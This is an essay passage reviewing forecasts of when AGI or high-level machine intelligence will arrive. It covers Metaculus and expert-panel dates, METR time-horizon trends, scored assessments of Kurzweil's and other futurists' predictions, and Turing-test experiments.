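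The median forecast on Metaculus was July 2032 in August 2025, with half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. By the end of October it had moved to June 2033, according to a Metaculus page from that month. It was September 2032 on the question page in March 2026, and October 2032 in the site's question list on 26 July. The net change over nearly a year was only three months, while the longest time horizon METR had measured rose more than fourfold. Better coding agents are weak evidence about AI's ability to build model cars, so the small change doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters failed to update.

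A "weakly general" system has to meet easier criteria, including passing a text-only Turing test and playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved from 11 April 2028 in early April 2026 to 23 August 2028 by late July. A question like this can stay open only because nobody has run the required test on one system, so its date is a poor measure of what AI can do.

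### How much the definitions explain

These forecasts disagree partly because they use different definitions. The Metaculus definition requires a system to pass four tests, while the institute's requires it to beat top professionals in every desk job, so it makes sense that the Metaculus date is 15 to 18 years earlier.

Differences in definition can't explain why the institute's panel gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents. HLMI has to do physical work too, and more cheaply than people, so it should arrive later than the institute's AGI. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for HLMI, and the institute's experts gave 2050 for AGI, even assuming that it arrives this century. The institute's requirement that most panellists agree might add a few years. Otherwise, the two groups seem to disagree about the speed of progress, or to have answered without comparing the definitions closely.

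Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought it did. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Another 5.9%, or about six people, thought superintelligence already existed. The sample is small, but it shows that two forecasters could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still give different dates for AGI.

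### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about long-term risks. The tournament rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, according to Hadshar. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, but the superforecasters also greatly underestimated the cost of the largest training run.

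The 2026 panel made a similar mistake, which became apparent within weeks. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives four hours for the same model. The experts' forecast amounts to one doubling every seven months, close to METR's slowest estimate of the trend. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, they would have predicted about 6.4 hours.

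They were even more cautious about an 80% horizon of eight hours, which the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. At METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours in August 2027, so an expert who answered 2030 must have expected progress to slow a lot. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

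Forecasters may also have underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, AI will have done this 14 years before the deadline.

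Forecasts about physical skills have erred in the other direction. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, but respondents to the 2023 survey were still forecasting when that would happen. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in about 2050, which looks far too late after the Olympiad result. These errors suggest that researchers overestimated how hard mathematics would be for AI and underestimated how hard handling cloth would be, both of which HLMI requires. The errors therefore don't show that every date should be earlier.

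### From months to decades

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where they get regular feedback and can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with forecasts 25 years ahead.

Errors in the doubling time also matter more in longer-range forecasts. The experts' seven-month figure and the popular four-month one give year-end forecasts that differ by less than a factor of two. But counting from April 2026, AI would take six years to reach an 80% horizon of one working year at the slower rate, and three and a half at the faster one. Longer-range forecasts also depend on things that near-term questions rarely test, such as whether AI begins to speed up AI research or governments decide to stop that research.

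Conditional questions are one way to connect the two. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate after hypothetical results in tests of AI research ability. If one of those results occurs, the matching forecasts can be tested, perhaps within a few years. The pilot's main purpose was to find out where experts and superforecasters disagree, and eighteen people are too few to establish what experts in general believe.

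## Past predictions scored against what happened

A forecast of superintelligence in 2045 can't be scored yet, but Kurzweil used the same exponential trends to make hundreds of smaller predictions, many of which have come due. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Several groups have checked the predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes his record the best-documented test of forecasting from exponential trends.

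### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil rated his own predictions highly. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. In a longer review later that year he counted 147 predictions and judged 127 of them (86%) entirely or essentially correct.

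Outsiders judged the predictions much less accurate. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them, in random order, as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or undecided. Statements that had come true by 2011 could count as true, because 2009 was clearly just a round ten years after 1999. Of the 531 ratings, 228 were true or weakly true, 245 were false or weakly false and 58 were undecided.

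One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the ratings, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changes the result. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the statements more harshly, but Armstrong and colleagues trust its scores less because that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

Armstrong recruited 34 assessors for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and they made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to judge only whether a statement was accurate, ignoring how trivial it was and the effects of COVID-19, which had moved many classes and meetings online by the time they scored the statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the ratings were true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with 10% undecided.

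| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 43% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

(The rest are undecided or, in Kurzweil's own count, partially correct. Armstrong and colleagues give 42% for the nine volunteers, apparently by adding two rounded figures.)

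The 2019 assessors agreed fairly well. On a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, the standard deviation of the ratings for a statement averaged 0.97. An even split between true and false would give 2, and ratings spread evenly across the scale would give 1.4. The most disputed statement had a standard deviation of 1.7. The assessors were unanimous on five statements, all of which they rated false.

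Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality hurt his accuracy a lot. He expected phone calls in 2019 to routinely include three-dimensional images, projected into the eyes so that a caller might seem to be in the room. He also expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in computer chips. His software predictions were more accurate. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which presents the 2009 results, points out that speech recognition, live captions and everyday machine translation became good only shortly before 2019, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods of the time.

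### Why the scores differ so much

A score depends first on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, for a score of one out of two. Counted as a single prediction, the sentence scores zero out of one, because both halves have to be right. A hundred such sentences would score 50% under the first method and 0% under the second, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

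Vague wording gives a scorer even more freedom. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he counted this as correct because many manufacturers were already stacking circuits vertically. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the market for other chips by 2015. Given those figures, a volunteer using Armstrong's scale would probably have chosen false or weakly false. Kurzweil also said in a 2005 talk that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, that is wrong, and if he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, it was already happening when he spoke.

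The statements also tend to succeed or fail together. Someone who expects Moore's law to continue can make one prediction about it, or separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and each program that needs a fast processor. Likewise, the slow progress of virtual reality counts against Kurzweil several times. The 105 statements are therefore much weaker evidence, for or against him, than 105 independent ones would be.

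A good score is also hard to define. Guessing doesn't give 50%, because most detailed claims about the future are false and most obvious ones are true. Armstrong and colleagues found the volunteers' 42% impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest idle computing power over the Internet to create virtual supercomputers. Some of Kurzweil's famous successes, though, were less original than they look. He gets credit for writing in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to libraries and databases, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

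The best baseline for Kurzweil's predictions would be what other people expected at the time. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading his book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would show whether Kurzweil predicted better than his readers did.

### Right but late

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. That may be good enough for a general picture of the future, but a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is mostly a date. Counting late successes also makes any forecaster look better over time, because most of these predictions stay true once they become true.

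Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of a machine that can pass as human moves from 2029 to 2039 if everything happens ten years later than he expects, or to 2059 if everything takes twice as long. His 2005 book put the Singularity in 2045, which the same corrections move to 2055 or 2085. His lower score for 2019 fits a growing delay a little better than a fixed one, but the evidence is weak because his predictions for 2019 were also bolder.

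Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement. They think his record validates continuing exponential trends in computing, but they take his self-assessment as a sign that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. Treating his record as validation of the trends seems too generous, because a prediction about phones or schools depends on both the trend and a guess about what people will want. If it succeeds or fails, we can't tell which of the two was responsible. Direct measurements of computer speed are a much better test of the trend.

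### Two verdicts on futurists

Karnofsky and the programmer Dan Luu both reviewed a wider group of futurists in 2022 and came to very different conclusions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study he commissioned from the research group Arb, which collected predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because their fame came from their stories and didn't depend on their predictions having been right.

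For predictions at least 30 years ahead, Arb's scores were 44% for Asimov, 47% for Clarke and 32% for Heinlein. On the predictions Arb rated difficult, Asimov and Clarke did better (48% and 58%), but Heinlein got one right out of 17. These figures leave out predictions that were ambiguous or nearly right. Counting them as wrong lowers the overall scores to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Karnofsky calls this record "fine", though he admits there is no clear benchmark. He rates Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine. He adds that these writers mostly made casual guesses, whereas forecasters of transformative AI have spent thousands of hours weighing the evidence. More effort should help, but it doesn't give forecasters the feedback they need to learn whether their methods work.

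Luu graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that none of them had a good record. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 predictions right, or 7%. Luu required every part of a prediction to be true as written. For example, Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because only neural networks were. Luu also declined to grade Kurzweil's predictions of computer speed, arguing that raw operations per second is a poor measure. The 7% therefore excludes the quantity that Kurzweil's method forecasts most directly, and mainly reflects his predictions about daily life.

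Luu rightly points out that 12% of ratings in the 2019 study is not the same as 12% of predictions. Averaging the ratings for each statement puts only three of the 105 statements closest to "true". But averaging also pulls scores towards the middle, and it puts only about 30% of the statements closest to "false", compared with 52% of the ratings. Luu's other complaint, that assessors skipped statements, matters less because 24 of the 34 assessors rated everything and supplied about four fifths of the ratings.

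The people Luu found more accurate, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail, while the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as Moore's law, to everything. Luu picked the accurate forecasters from memory, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Luu also objected that Cotra's model depended on a guess about future hardware prices, but that guess turned out to be one of the model's better inputs.

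Past forecasters' overconfidence seems better established than their inaccuracy. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener got about 45% of their predictions right in *The Year 2000*, a forecast from the 1960s, but a researcher at Open Philanthropy interpreted them as claiming 90 to 95% confidence. If forecasters of superintelligence are equally overconfident, their dates could still be useful, but their ranges should be much wider.

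### Twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, 62 of them from experts and 33 from non-experts such as journalists and writers. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year with a 50% probability. If a predictor gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something short of human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

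About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts, so the joke that it is always 20 years away has some truth in it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

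They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts' and from 15 earlier predictions that had failed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with groups this small, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points in the share choosing that range could easily be chance. The failed predictions are also a biased sample, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which rules out most long-range ones. AI Impacts also later reported an error in the charts behind the comparison.

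The better reason to doubt the experts is how much they disagreed. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, so most must be badly wrong, whatever the right answer is. Armstrong and Sotala blame this mainly on a lack of feedback, since nobody has built human-level AI before. They add that people can predict the results of steady work, such as faster chips, much better than new ideas. This fits the record of Bostrom and Moravec, whose hardware dates held up better than most dates for AI itself.

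The latest AI Impacts survey gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 18 years, which is in the usual range for such predictions. The Metaculus forecast for general AI is about six years, well below that range. Forecasters have therefore partly moved away from the usual range. Their newer dates will be tested sooner, but the shift doesn't show that those dates are right.

### The dates of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

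Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. Since he called this only more likely than not, the miss is moderate evidence against his judgement. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, but the range of dates he gave extends to 2030.

Kurzweil's first major forecast is that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by convincing human judges in a typed conversation that it is a person. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, expected that by around 2000 a machine would fool about 30% of judges after five minutes of questioning.

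Machines have since done much better than that, though at least a decade late. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and decide which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, reached 23%, so a fair number of judges were easy to fool.

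The bet requires a much tougher test. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as most of the people. Two hours is 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's judges had, which gives a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for inconsistencies. The experiment makes a win for Kurzweil look more likely, but it doesn't settle the bet, which runs until the end of 2029.
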